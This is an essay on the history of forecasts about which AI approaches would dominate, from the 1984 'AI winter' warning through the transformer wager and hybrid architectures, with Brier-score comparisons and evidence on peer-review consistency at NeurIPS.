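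At the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a panel discussed whether the AI boom could last. Its chair, Drew McDermott of Yale, described a worst case, which he called an "AI winter". Within five years, Strategic Computing would fail, Japan would give up on the Fifth Generation, every AI startup would go under and large companies would lose interest. Researchers would then rename their projects, because nobody would fund anything called AI.

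The panelists had good reason to worry about inflated expectations, because the same thing had happened before. In 1960, Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to take over every human function in organizations in much less than 25 years. Britain cut its AI research after a critical government report in 1973, and DARPA cut its academic AI funding in 1973 and 1974.

Most of McDermott's worst-case scenario came true. According to the list that Church reprints, the Lisp machine market collapsed in 1987, Strategic Computing canceled new spending on AI in 1988, and expert systems slowly declined to their lowest point by 1993. The list gives 1987 to 1993 as one of the two worst periods for AI. The collapse was milder than McDermott's scenario, since some companies survived and some funding continued.

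McDermott, the panel's chair, said at the time that he thought neither the worst case nor a milder version was very likely, although people often remember the panel as having predicted the collapse. He described the danger so that researchers could prevent it by educating the public and being more careful about what they promised. The panel identified the right danger and its causes, but McDermott underestimated the probability. If "not very likely" meant 20%, his Brier score is 0.64, which is better than the 1.00 of someone who was certain that funding would hold up but worse than the 0.25 of someone who gave even odds.

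This is the only case in the table in which a persistence forecast clearly did worse. Any experienced researcher could see that promises exceeded results. That observation and an earlier example of the same cycle were enough for the warning, even without knowledge of which methods would work.

The warning was also little help in predicting the direction of research. Symbolic AI still led in 1989, after much of the money had gone. Funding did affect the direction later, in a way the panel hadn't discussed. Church, who helped bring statistical methods back into language research around 1990, thinks the field welcomed them partly because they arrived during a funding winter. After repeated disappointments, researchers liked an approach that gave dependable results on simpler tasks.

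### Two bets over dinner, 1995

The support vector machine and some of the most successful early neural networks came from the same department at Bell Labs, headed by Larry Jackel. In *Data Mining History*, Isabelle Guyon recalls that in the early 1990s everybody there was working on multilayer perceptrons, while Vladimir Vapnik was promoting an algorithm he had invented in the 1960s. Bernhard Boser programmed it, and Guyon then suggested adding the kernel trick, a mathematical shortcut that lets the algorithm draw curved boundaries between classes. Vapnik resisted at first because the idea came from a rival team at his old institute in Russia.

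On March 14, 1995, Jackel and Vapnik wrote down two bets, each for one fancy dinner. Yann LeCun signed as the witness.

Jackel and Vapnik made two bets. In the first, Jackel bet that by March 14, 2000, people would understand quantitatively, with clear conditions and bounds, why big neural networks trained on large databases worked fairly well. Vapnik bet that they wouldn't, but he would still win if he found the explanation himself. In the second, Vapnik bet that by March 14, 2005, no one in their right mind would use neural networks essentially like those of 1995, and Jackel bet that someone would.

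Each man lost the bet he had proposed. By 2000, nobody had an explanation of the kind Jackel expected. Bounds on the errors of neural networks existed, but for large networks they were far too loose to explain the good results. In 2005, sensible people were still using neural networks much like those of 1995. In *Interview with Yann LeCun, Deep Learning Expert, Director of Facebook AI Lab* (Piatetsky, 2014), LeCun said that one Bell Labs system was reading 10% to 20% of all the checks in the US in the late 1990s. He also said that many of the successful applications of 2014 were "altogether not very different" from the neural networks of the late 1980s and early 1990s.

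Both men had reasonable grounds. Vapnik had developed a theory of *capacity control*, which means limiting how complicated a pattern a program can fit so that it doesn't just memorize its examples. According to LeCun, Vapnik worried that neural networks had no equally good way to do this. LeCun replied that this mattered less than being able to carry out a complicated function with limited computation. A convolutional network could cope efficiently with shifts, rotations and changes in lighting, but a support vector machine working directly on pixels couldn't.

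Jackel and Vapnik each bet a dinner on a forecast that overestimated how much theory would matter, and both lost. Jackel expected that if neural networks kept working, someone would soon explain why. Vapnik expected people to stop using a method without a good explanation once they had one with a better theory. Banks kept using neural networks without an explanation of why they worked, so a forecast of no change would have been right in both cases.

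Vapnik would have done better to bet on which method researchers would prefer. Many had moved to support vector machines by 2005, but he had bet on whether anyone would still use neural networks, and a method can keep some users long after many others have left it. He also saw some merit in neural networks. In a later set of lecture notes, he listed them with support vector machines among the algorithms of the 1990s that could generalize from complicated data. In KDnuggets' *Does Deep Learning Come from the Devil?* (2015), he acknowledges that deep learning gets impressive practical results, but says that it has the flavor of brute force.

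### Neural networks around 2000

Neural networks had become unpopular by 2000. *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (Simard, Steinkraus and Platt of Microsoft, 2003) reports that the organizers of the 2000 NIPS conference (now NeurIPS) had pointed out that having "neural networks" in a paper's title was negatively correlated with acceptance. "Support vector machines", "Bayesian networks" and "variational methods" were positively correlated with it.

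Simard and colleagues gave no figures, and the correlation doesn't prove that reviewers were prejudiced. The papers on neural networks may have been weaker, perhaps because the strongest researchers had already moved to other methods. Still, the correlation is unusually direct evidence of what looked promising at the field's main conference, Neural Information Processing Systems.

The same paper contained evidence in favor of neural networks. On MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, a convolutional network misclassified 0.4% of the 10,000 test images (about 40), the best result the paper's authors knew of. The best support vector machine in their comparison misclassified 0.6% (about 60).

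Most of this lead came from extra training data. Simard and colleagues had made new examples by distorting the original digits to imitate the wobble of a writer's hand. When the convolutional network used only the simpler distortions that the support vector machine had used, such as shifting and rotating the digits, its error rate was 0.6%, the same as the support vector machine's. So the result suggested that neural networks improved with more data, though it didn't show that they were better on the same data. The improvement with more data was the more useful clue to what happened later.

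Some researchers knew about such results but gave them little weight. An interviewer quoted by Liu remembered the Stanford researcher Daphne Koller telling him in about 2003 that the best handwriting systems were neural networks, but were so ad hoc that people shouldn't focus on them. Peter Norvig, a coauthor of the standard AI textbook, replied that the digit systems were probably overfitted to their data, but in hindsight he thought their success should have been a sign that the approach was good.

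In a lecture on the history of backpropagation, Geoffrey Hinton, whose team won the 2012 ImageNet contest, argued that the field had mistaken practical limits for a limit of the method. In the 1990s, people generally thought that backpropagation had failed because it couldn't make good use of many layers. Support vector machines took less expertise, gave repeatable results and had a better theory. Hinton said that computers had been thousands of times too slow and labeled datasets hundreds of times too small. He added that researchers had usually started training with weights that were too small, so the correction signal faded before it reached the early layers.

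Researchers already knew about the fading signal. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) credits Sepp Hochreiter's 1991 thesis with formally identifying it. They knew much less about how large a network had to be. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, LeCun's document-reading network of 1998 had seven layers and 60,000 adjustable parameters. The 2012 ImageNet winner had only one more layer but 60 million parameters, about a thousand times as many. This fits Hinton's explanation well.

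In *Yann Response*, LeCun writes that the machine learning community abandoned neural networks for over ten years despite ample evidence that they worked. He blames this more on the field's attitude than on its equipment. In his view, researchers chose methods with mathematical guarantees over methods that performed better, like someone who looks for lost keys only under the street light.

Hinton and LeCun are probably both right, but about different tasks. Neural networks could already read digits in the 1990s, but they did badly on larger, more complex images. A researcher in 2000 who wanted good results on such images within a few years had little reason to use neural networks. The field's preference for theory may explain why so few people took the digit results as a hint about what larger networks could do.

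A forecaster in 1995 would have struggled to date the return of neural networks because nobody had a reliable estimate of how much more computing power they needed. Hinton gave his figure of a thousand times more only after the fact. A forecaster who had known that figure, and had expected the computing power available for a given price to double every 18 months to two years, would have predicted a date between 2010 and 2015, since a thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings. The computer scientist Rich Sutton later drew a general lesson about the value of computation from cases like this.

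A persistence forecast made in 2000 would have favored support vector machines. It would have been right in 2010 and 2011, since support vector machines won the ImageNet contest in both years, but wrong by 2015. The Understanding AI article describes an AI course its writer took at Princeton in the fall of 2008, in which both the lecture on neural networks and the textbook gave him the impression that the subject was a backwater.

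### Church's pendulum

Kenneth Church forecast a change in the opposite direction. He thought the field swung between *rationalism* and *empiricism*, changing direction every two decades. By rationalism he meant studying language through explicit rules and structures, as the linguist Noam Chomsky did, and by empiricism he meant learning patterns from large amounts of text. Empiricism dominated in the 1950s, rationalism in the 1970s and empiricism again in the 1990s, so he listed "2010s: A Return to Rationalism?" next.

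Church's draft is dated May 2007, but it cites a study from 2008, so he must have finished that version later. By the time the journal published the paper in October 2011, part of the decade the forecast covered had already passed. The forecast therefore looked only a few years ahead.

Church gave two kinds of reason. One was the pattern itself, which he explained by saying that his generation had rebelled against its teachers and its students would presumably do the same. The pattern was weak evidence because it consisted of only two changes of direction. Church was open about this. He fitted the line in his chart showing the recent growth of empiricism to surveys of conference papers, but he said he had drawn the longer oscillation "to make a point".

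Church's other reason was stronger. Researchers had done well with *n*-grams, which predict a word from the few words before it. But in "the keys to the old cabinet are", the verb has to agree with "keys", five words earlier, so a model that sees only the previous three words can get this right only by luck. Church expected his generation to solve the easy problems, which he called "low hanging fruit", and leave long-distance ones like this to its students. He admitted that attempts to handle such unusual cases had so far tended to break more than they fixed.

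In the abstract of the published version, Church (2011) forecast more specifically that machine translation would make increasing use of "richer and richer linguistic representations". He had already seen researchers add syntax to their statistical systems, especially for language pairs with very different word orders, such as English and Japanese.

The field moved beyond *n*-grams, as Church had expected, but with neural networks. From about 2014, neural translation systems began to replace systems that combined statistics with explicit syntax. Transformers later learned the relations between distant words from text, without a linguist describing them. Church correctly identified the problem that the next approach would have to solve, but wrongly assumed that the people who had been pointing it out would be the ones to solve it.

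The accuracy of a persistence forecast depends on the categories it uses. Someone who predicted in 2008 or 2011 that language research would keep using methods that learn from data would have been right throughout the 2010s, but a prediction that *n*-grams and similar statistical models would keep the lead would have been wrong before the end of the decade. Church gave no probability, and his question mark suggests that he wasn't certain, so his forecast can't be scored exactly.

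Ten years after the paper came out, Church returned to it with the linguist Mark Liberman in *The Future of Computational Linguistics* (Church and Liberman, 2021). They say that the next generation did rebel, but that the rebellion "took an unexpected turn" toward neural networks. Their new list has "Empiricism III" where the old one had a possible return to rationalism. This makes the forecast partly right, but only by changing what counts as a rebellion, since students who replace one way of learning from data with another haven't returned to their grandparents' views.

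They also came to regret the metaphor of a pendulum, because several approaches usually exist at the same time, sometimes in the work of one person. In their account, the next dominant approach can always be found beforehand in some community that seems marginal. That was true of neural networks in 2000, but it doesn't help forecasters much, because most marginal communities never become dominant. They expected some combination of logic, probability and neural networks in different proportions from those of 2021, which almost any outcome would fit.

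## How have forecasts made since 2012 turned out?

Deep learning became the leading approach to machine learning in 2012 and still was in December 2026, so anyone who predicted only that it would last has been right so far. Most well-known forecasters instead expected deep learning, or some central part of it, to be replaced. These forecasters are as unrepresentative as the famous cases from before 2012, but several have since graded their own forecasts, which makes their reasoning easier to check.

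### The count of 16,625 papers

Hao's count appeared in *MIT Technology Review* in January 2019, with a subtitle suggesting that the era of deep learning "may come to an end". The argument came from Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, who reasoned that a different technique had dominated each decade and that the 2020s should follow the same pattern.

The papers gave this forecast little support. The archive began in 1993, so the count covered only three of the six periods of dominance in the pattern. In the last years of the count, neural networks were still gaining on Bayesian networks, support vector machines and other rivals. From the curves alone, a reader would have expected deep learning to keep growing.

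Deep learning was still leading almost eight years later. The forecast gave no date beyond "soon", and three years of the decade remain, so Domingos could still be right about the 2020s. If we turn his pattern into the ten-year guess, deep learning had a 43% chance of lasting from January 2019 to December 2026. The Brier score for that guess is 0.32, compared with 0.25 for even odds and 0 for a forecast that was certain deep learning would last.

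A big change did happen within deep learning. Transformers, which were a year and a half old at the time of Hao's chart, went on to replace recurrent networks in language and many convolutional networks in vision. The chart put all neural networks in one category, so it couldn't have shown a shift from one kind to another.

### Brooks's "next big thing"

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who used to run MIT's AI laboratory, published a list of dated predictions on January 1, 2018, and promised to review them every year until 2050. He predicted that a generally accepted "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He added that somebody was already working on it and that papers about it existed.

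In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) answers "No and yes" to whether he saw large language models coming. He had no idea in 2018 that language models would be the next big thing, although the key paper, which introduced the transformer, had appeared in June 2017. They became the next big thing in 2023, and he says he was lucky to get the date right.

The date was still a risky forecast, because under the ten-year guess the first such change after January 2018 had only a 24% chance of falling between 2023 and 2027. The remark about existing papers was much safer, because approaches usually exist for years before they become dominant. Even in January 2023, a month after ChatGPT became famous, Brooks thought the next big thing might be neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules, so he would have named the wrong successor.

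Brooks was right about when the public and the field would get excited about something new, but he expected it to be "beyond deep learning" and to replace that approach. Language models are deep neural networks, and Brooks himself describes them as built on top of the older kind. Taken literally, his forecast hasn't come true yet, and its deadline is a year away.

Brooks also predicted that by 2020 the popular press would be running stories that the era of deep learning was over. Hao's article came close to being one, so Brooks was roughly right about the press coverage, though the era of deep learning had not ended.

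### LeCun's cake and Hinton's doubts

At the main machine learning conference in December 2016, Yann LeCun compared intelligence to a cake. The cake was unsupervised or predictive learning, in which a program predicts one part of its data from the rest. The icing was supervised learning, which needs labels from people, and the cherry was reinforcement learning.

His reason was the amount of information each kind of training example provides. A reward at the end of a game gives a program a few bits, and a label gives it between ten and ten thousand. Predicting the next frames of a video gives it millions, because the program can check its guess against every pixel. Supervised learning was the standard method at the time, and Hao still described it in 2019 as the most used and by far the most practical.

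Language models soon confirmed LeCun's forecast. They learn mostly by predicting words in unlabeled text, and supervised training became a smaller, later step. LeCun has kept his ranking, but in 2019 he renamed unsupervised learning "self-supervised learning". He reads the success of language models as support for learning by prediction, though he denies that predicting *text* is enough for human-level intelligence. His forecast is one of the few famous ones from the period that beat persistence, and he made it by estimating a quantity instead of judging which research community was doing well.

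Geoffrey Hinton, who had done much to popularize backpropagation, told the news site Axios in September 2017 that he was "deeply suspicious" of it. "My view is throw it all away and start again," he said. He didn't think the brain used backpropagation, and said people clearly don't need so many labeled examples to learn.

Researchers removed the need for labels and kept backpropagation. When a program learns to predict the next word, the text already contains the correct answer, so the program can learn from billions of unlabeled sentences. Backpropagation works as well for training it as it did for image classifiers. Hinton was right that the need for labels limited the systems of 2017, but wrong to blame backpropagation.

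In December 2022, Geoffrey Hinton tried to replace backpropagation with the forward-forward algorithm, which trains each layer without sending an error signal backward through the network. He reported that it was somewhat slower than backpropagation and didn't generalize quite as well on several small problems. A few months later, he reversed his earlier view of how backpropagation compares with the brain, saying that backpropagation might be the better learning algorithm. A forecast made in 2017 that the field would keep using backpropagation would have been right throughout.

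### Marcus's wall

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, listed ten weaknesses of deep learning in a January 2018 paper, *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*. They included its need for large amounts of data, its trouble with open-ended inference and its failure to distinguish causes from correlations. He thought the approach might be nearing a wall, but he wanted researchers to supplement it rather than abandon it, especially with the explicit symbols used in older AI. In March 2022 he went further in an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*.

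If a wall means that larger deep learning systems stop improving, OpenAI's release of GPT-4 about a year later showed that the essay was wrong. Systems have kept improving since. The Chinese company Moonshot reports that its 2026 language model Kimi K3 reproduced a set of results in computational astrophysics in about two hours, reading and comparing more than 20 papers, writing over 3,000 lines of code and finding inconsistencies in published formulas. *Kimi K3* (Kimi, 2026) estimates that an experienced researcher would have needed one to two weeks.

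Marcus judges his record differently. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had ridiculed the 2022 essay, but in 2026 he said he would bet that there is "another new architecture to find". He expected it to be as big an improvement as transformers were over LSTMs, the recurrent networks they replaced. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus treats this as a concession that scaling alone won't lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), as he had argued all along.

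Altman was answering a question about which research area people undervalue, and he could bet that something better exists without predicting that current models will stall. But Marcus has a fair case on the narrower point about scaling *alone*. Since 2024, companies have added much more reinforcement learning, and their models now run programs and search the web, which supplies some of the symbolic machinery he asked for. These additions work through the neural network, though, and none has replaced it as the main part of the system. His claim that deep learning can't reach AGI without something more is hard to score because he gave no date.

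### Reinforcement learning after AlphaGo

When Hao counted papers, reinforcement learning looked like the next leading method. Mentions of it in abstracts had risen steeply, and she called its growth the "third and final shift" in the data. Domingos recalled that supervised-learning researchers used to make fun of it. Hao dates the change to October 2015, when DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, beat the European champion, Fan Hui. She says it beat the world champion, but its famous match against Lee Sedol was not until March 2016.

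More victories followed in 2019, in the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II. But these programs learned from enormous numbers of simulated games, and most useful tasks have no simulator and no clear score. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 showed how much a network could learn from predicting text, and researchers' attention moved to language models.

Reinforcement learning kept a minor role in language models. Companies used it to adjust trained models toward answers that people preferred, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT in 2022. In 2023 researchers found a way to do this without reinforcement learning. Anyone who had predicted in 2018 that reinforcement learning would keep rising would have looked badly wrong by 2023.

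Reinforcement learning became popular again because language models had become good enough to learn from it. If a program is rewarded only for solving a hard mathematics problem, an untrained network will practically never produce a correct solution, so it has nothing to learn from. A language model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 96% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts.

One widely used method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares a model's attempts at the same problem with each other. If two of eight answers are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each answer's score is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation, so the correct answers score about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less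 likely.

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained this way to reason at length before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its own method in January 2025. Reinforcement learning alone raised its R1-Zero model's score from 15.6% to 71.0% on the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics exam. By 2026, models were practising on whole computer tasks. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* describes training in 51 million sandboxes, which are small isolated computers where the model can try things out.

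The return of reinforcement learning complicates LeCun's ranking. When xAI presented its Grok 4 model in July 2025, it showed about as much computation going to reinforcement learning as to prediction. But LeCun had ranked the types of learning by information per example, with reinforcement learning last, and he still seems right about that. A model may write 10,000 words attempting a mathematics problem and receive only one bit of feedback, whether its answer was right or wrong. The researcher Andrej Karpathy described this in 2025 as "sucking supervision through a straw". The method works anyway because the feedback concerns something people want, and because prediction has already taught the model nearly everything it needs for the attempt.

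### The transformer wager

In early 2022 the machine learning researcher Jonathan Frankle made a public bet with Sasha Rush, a language researcher at Cornell Tech (*transformers-bet*, srush, 2022). Frankle bet that on January 1, 2027, a "Transformer-like" model would still have the best results on most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing.

Rush gave his reasons in a 2022 episode of the CS224U podcast. He had become interested in S4, a *state space model* that processes a sequence without attention and was doing well on various tasks. He had also prepared a talk on how transformers had changed in five years, and concluded that nothing important was different. The gains had come from datasets and training, and code from 2017 would still look familiar. This disappointed him, and he wanted to believe that someone like Albert Gu, who had worked on S4 with a small budget, could invent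 something radically new.

By October 2022, seven months after making the wager, he expected to lose it. He said that training a very large model means planning years ahead, so people would avoid major changes even if a better design existed. Manufacturers would also build transformers into their hardware, which would make alternatives even harder to explore. He called the wager a bet on "the sociology of science" as much as on language processing.

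His revised view was more accurate than his original one, but he was also partly right about Gu, who later developed Mamba, a descendant of S4. Several companies have since combined Mamba with attention, including Nvidia in its Nemotron 3 Super model, which is covered in *Nvidia's Open Salvo, OpenAI's Amazon Deal, Grok Cuts Video Prices*.

### Mixed designs

An attention layer compares each token (a word or part of a word) with all the earlier ones, so a text twice as long takes about four times as much computation. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* cites a proof that this fourfold increase is unavoidable for full attention unless a basic conjecture about computation is false. A recurrent layer avoids it by carrying a fixed-size memory through the text.

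Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, used a recurrent layer called Gated DeltaNet. Its memory is a table of numbers, **S**, which changes at each token *t* as follows:

**S**ₜ = **S**ₜ₋₁ αₜ(**I** − 2βₜ**k**ₜ**k**ₜᵀ) + **v**ₜ**k**ₜᵀ

The layer stores a value **v** under a key **k**, a list of numbers that works like a label. **I** is the identity matrix, which leaves the table unchanged, and α, between 0 and 1, makes old contents fade. β, also between 0 and 1, controls what happens to a value already stored under the same key. Apart from the fading, the layer multiplies that value by 1 − 2β, so at β = 0.5 the new value replaces the old one, and as β approaches 1 the old value changes sign. A sign that flips each time something occurs records whether it has occurred an odd or even number of times, which is the parity problem from *Perceptrons*.

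Transformers are unreliable at this kind of step-by-step tracking, while recurrent layers are bad at copying and exact recall because their small memory can't hold everything. Merrill and colleagues therefore combined the two, using three recurrent layers for each attention layer, and compared this model with Olmo 3, a transformer of nearly the same size that was trained in nearly the same way.

The mixed model and the transformer each had about seven billion parameters, but the mixed model reached the transformer's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens. After a second stage of training, it scored higher in every general area tested, though slightly lower on one separate programming test. For a text of about 32,000 tokens, one of its recurrent layers stores about 1 megabyte in memory, compared with 128 megabytes for a common type of full attention layer.

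It is less clear how much of the biggest reported gain comes from the design. On a test of using very long texts, the mixed model scored 85.0 and the transformer 70.9. But Merrill and colleagues had also changed the method of preparing the model for long texts. With the transformer's method, the mixed model scored 76.9, so the design accounts for at most six of the fourteen points. They also admit that there is no consensus on whether such benefits justify the risk of switching. Li and Merrill (2026) say it is unclear which data or abilities drive the benefits.

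Some companies have taken the risk. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2025) reported that a mixed design with a similar recurrent layer beat full attention in fair comparisons on short texts, long texts and reinforcement learning. Nine months later, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes as essentially the same design enlarged from 48 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. Of its 93 layers, 69 use the recurrent mechanism and 24 use attention. The K3.1 Pro version of November 2026 keeps all 69 recurrent layers and reduces the computation in the attention layers by letting each token attend to at most 2,048 selected positions.

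Rush had expected nobody to take such a risk with a very large model, but Moonshot took it before his wager ended. Moonshot could make the change gradually. Researchers in 2012 had to choose between deep learning and hand-designed features, whereas a company can now replace three-quarters of a transformer's attention layers and keep the rest, along with most of its software and training methods.

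### What counts as a transformer?

The wager's wording doesn't settle whether K3 is "Transformer-like". A trader on *Is attention all you need?*, a play-money Manifold market on the wager's outcome, asked Rush about mixtures of experts, which use only a few of their many subnetworks ("experts") for each token. According to the trader, Rush said these count as transformers as long as the experts are transformers. Another trader asked about models that mix attention with other layers but got no ruling from Rush.

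Other markets have different rules for what counts as a new architecture. Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* counts any recognizable transformer, and requires a successor to be at least as different from transformers as they are from recurrent networks. K3 would probably still be a transformer by that rule. In Manifold's *Will there be a significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture*, a "significant fusion" of a transformer with other components can count as a new architecture if it is also better in some important way and about equal elsewhere. Traders put the chance of a significant advancement at 28% in May 2026. An automated trader had estimated 75% because of a new version of Mamba, and another trader told it to recheck the criteria.

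These differences affect the odds on the wager. Two users, will_aldred and elifland, posted the same question on the forecasting site Metaculus in May 2024. The table compares the odds on both sites with the ten-year guess, applied here to transformers.

| Date | Site | Chance that transformers lead on January 1, 2027 | Ten-year guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Metaculus | 72% | 79% |
| August 2025 | Manifold | 56% | 86% |
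| November 2025 | Metaculus | 98% | 89% |
| April 2026 | Manifold | 64% | 93% |

Manifold's figures probably reflect the wording of the questions more than traders' views of the technology. On the market with the clear rule, traders gave transformers a 97% chance in December 2025 of still leading at the start of 2026. Traders that confident had little reason to give only 64% a few months later, unless they were unsure how the wager would be judged. Trading volume was also low, and the Metaculus figure came from at most 20 people.

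In July 2020, Metaculus began asking whether designs derived from the transformer would still be the state of the art for language modeling in December 2025. *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art*, a copy of the question credited to Matthew_Barnett, gives the forecast as 85% in October 2024. It was 87% the following January, and Metaculus showed it at 94% in November 2025. Transformers did still lead. *Beyond Standard LLMs*, by Raschka, counts GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Grok 4 among them. The October 2024 forecast, which drew on more than sixty forecasters, therefore scores 0.02, which is good. The ten-year guess uses no information about transformers, but it would have given 89% and scored slightly better, at 0.01.

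With less than four weeks left, Frankle is almost certain to win. If mixed models count as transformer-like, transformers have no serious rival. If they don't, Frankle would lose only if a mixed model led on most benchmarks, and Moonshot said when it released its mixed model K3 that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. The State of AI Report noted, when scoring its own forecasts, that K3 reached first place on one web programming leaderboard in July 2026. Some doubt remains because the companies with the strongest models don't publish their full designs.

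### What will follow language models?

Researchers now disagree about whether language models need a successor. The AAAI surveyed 475 people for the report of its panel on the future of research (AAAI, 2025). According to van der Weij, 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Most language researchers also doubted in 2022 that scaling would be enough.

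According to The Decoder, 67% of respondents were academics and 53% were from North America. Van der Weij adds that 19% came from companies, where nearly all the largest models are made. The question had no deadline, so the majority view can be proved wrong, if scaling produces AGI, but never right. The question also covered all current approaches, so the answers don't show what respondents thought of language models in particular.

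At Davos in January 2025, LeCun said that within five years "nobody in their right mind" would use language models of the current kind, at least as the central component of an AI system. He had witnessed a 1995 bet in which Vapnik made a prediction about neural networks in almost the same words. Vapnik lost because sensible people kept using neural networks that worked. LeCun's prediction is easier to fulfill because it is limited to the central component, but it still requires practically everyone to switch by January 2030.

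He argues that text records little about the world. In his view, a program that has to act should predict the results of its actions in an abstract form, since nobody can foresee every pixel of a video. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to build such *world models* at his own company. No world model has yet come near the leading language models in general use.

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, objected in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models learn what a person would say and have no goal in the world against which their answers could be judged right or wrong. He expects systems that learn continually from their own experience to overtake them. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems partly answers this objection, since a program that fails its tests is wrong whatever people would have written. But today's models, unlike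 animals, mostly stop learning when training ends.

One forecast about continual learning has already failed. *2025 in AI predictions* lists a writer's prediction that a small model that keeps updating itself would match GPT-4 within six months, and marks it false. Some defenders of current models reply that continual learning may matter less as models take in longer texts. K3 can read a million tokens at once, so a user can give it a lot of new material without retraining it. Whether this can replace learning over months of work is one of the main points in dispute.

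Ilya Sutskever, a coauthor of the 2012 ImageNet winner and a former chief scientist of OpenAI, was once a leading advocate of scaling. In November 2025 he divided the field's recent history into an age of research up to 2020, an age of scaling until 2025, and a new age of research. He argued that models still generalize far worse than people and that a hundred times more computation wouldn't transform them. He expected a system that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years, between 2030 and 2045.

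People who build the largest models mostly disagree. Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind said in the same month that Gemini 3 had improved on its predecessor as much as any earlier version had, with "no walls in sight". In Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman says that the debate about how far text models can go is over and that "it is going to go to AGI", though he gives no date. These people have seen results that others haven't, but they also have a large financial stake in the answer.

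Supporters of scaling and supporters of new designs can both cite recent results. Moonshot's K3 is the largest open model so far, and 69 of its layers don't use ordinary attention. Moonshot says K3 turned computation into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, and credits changes in design, training and data together. Altman has backed both views, since he runs the company that is scaling language models and also bets that a better architecture exists.

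Brooks made his next set of forecasts in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, published in March 2025 and running until January 1, 2036. One is that academics will try out "neuralish" systems that go well beyond the simple units of 1960, which add up weighted inputs and still underlie today's networks. He expects several candidates by 2036 but no clear winner. He expects these attempts because training runs cost billions of dollars and the largest models need more than a terabyte of memory, so anyone who found a cheaper kind of unit, network or learning method would profit enormously. He thinks moving from a laboratory demonstration to a product takes longer than people assume, and that displacing the current approach will take longer still.

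This is mostly a persistence forecast, but it is bolder than it looks. Under the ten-year guess, today's approach has only about a one-in-three chance of lasting that long. The mixed designs of 2026 don't count against Brooks, because they still use weighted sums and backpropagation.

He also predicts that useful language models will need to explain which data led to which outputs, and that companies will compete over the mechanisms that keep models within bounds. In his first review, he cited the source links that Google's Gemini now provides and the rapid progress of coding assistants. The prediction about explanation will be hard to score because he gave no measure of how much explanation is enough.

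### The scores

Most of these forecasters gave no probability, so the table compares them with persistence in words.

| Forecast | Made | Outcome by December 2026 | Compared with persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun: predictive learning matters most, reinforcement learning least | December 2016 | First part right; reinforcement learning has grown since 2024 | Better |
| Hinton: the field should discard backpropagation and start again | September 2017 | Backpropagation still trains the leading models | Worse |
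| Brooks: a "next big thing" beyond deep learning between 2023 and 2027 | January 2018 | Right on timing if language models count | Better if they count; otherwise still open |
| Marcus: deep learning is hitting a wall | March 2022 | Large improvements continued | Worse |
| Hao, from Domingos: the era of deep learning may soon end | January 2019 | Deep learning still leads | Worse so far |
| Rush: transformers will have lost the lead by January 1, 2027 | March 2022 | Almost certainly wrong | Worse |
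| Frankle: a transformer-like model will still lead then | March 2022 | Almost certainly right | The same forecast |
| Metaculus: 85% that transformers lead in December 2025 | October 2024 | They did | Slightly worse (0.02 against 0) |
| LeCun: nobody sensible will build AI systems around current language models by 2030 | January 2025 | Open | Persistence ahead so far |
| Brooks: several new kinds of neural computation but no clear winner by 2036 | March 2025 | Open | Nearly the same forecast |

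## Can reviewers, experts or statistical models pick the ideas that will succeed?

There are too few well-known forecasts about whole approaches to show how skilled the forecasters were. Judgments of single papers and ideas provide far larger samples, because conferences review thousands of papers a year before anyone knows which will matter. Reviewers can recognize weak papers, but they mostly can't tell which good ones will become influential. A statistical model did better than experts in one small test, though such models seem to lose accuracy when new cases differ from their training data.

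### Two committees for the same papers

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, the program chairs of the 2014 NeurIPS conference, sent about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions, picked at random, to two separate committees (*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021). Of the 166 papers that completed the process, the committees both accepted 22, both rejected 101, and disagreed on the other 43 (26%).

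The committees accepted 43 and 44 papers, so each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would have disagreed on 37.5% of all the papers, so the reviewers did better than chance, but not by much. The figure of one half is uncertain because so few papers were accepted. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that a second committee would accept somewhere between 38% and 62% of the papers the first accepted.

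An analysis of why the committees disagreed treated each review score as the sum of three parts: the quality that all reviewers saw in the paper, the reviewer's general leniency, and the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. The variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. About half of the variation that remained after correcting for leniency came from opinions that other reviewers didn't share.

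The chairs of the 2021 conference repeated the experiment with 882 papers. According to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023), the two committees disagreed on 23%, and each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Many of these papers were borderline, and the disagreement falls to 16% if near misses count as agreement. But on 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite decisions.

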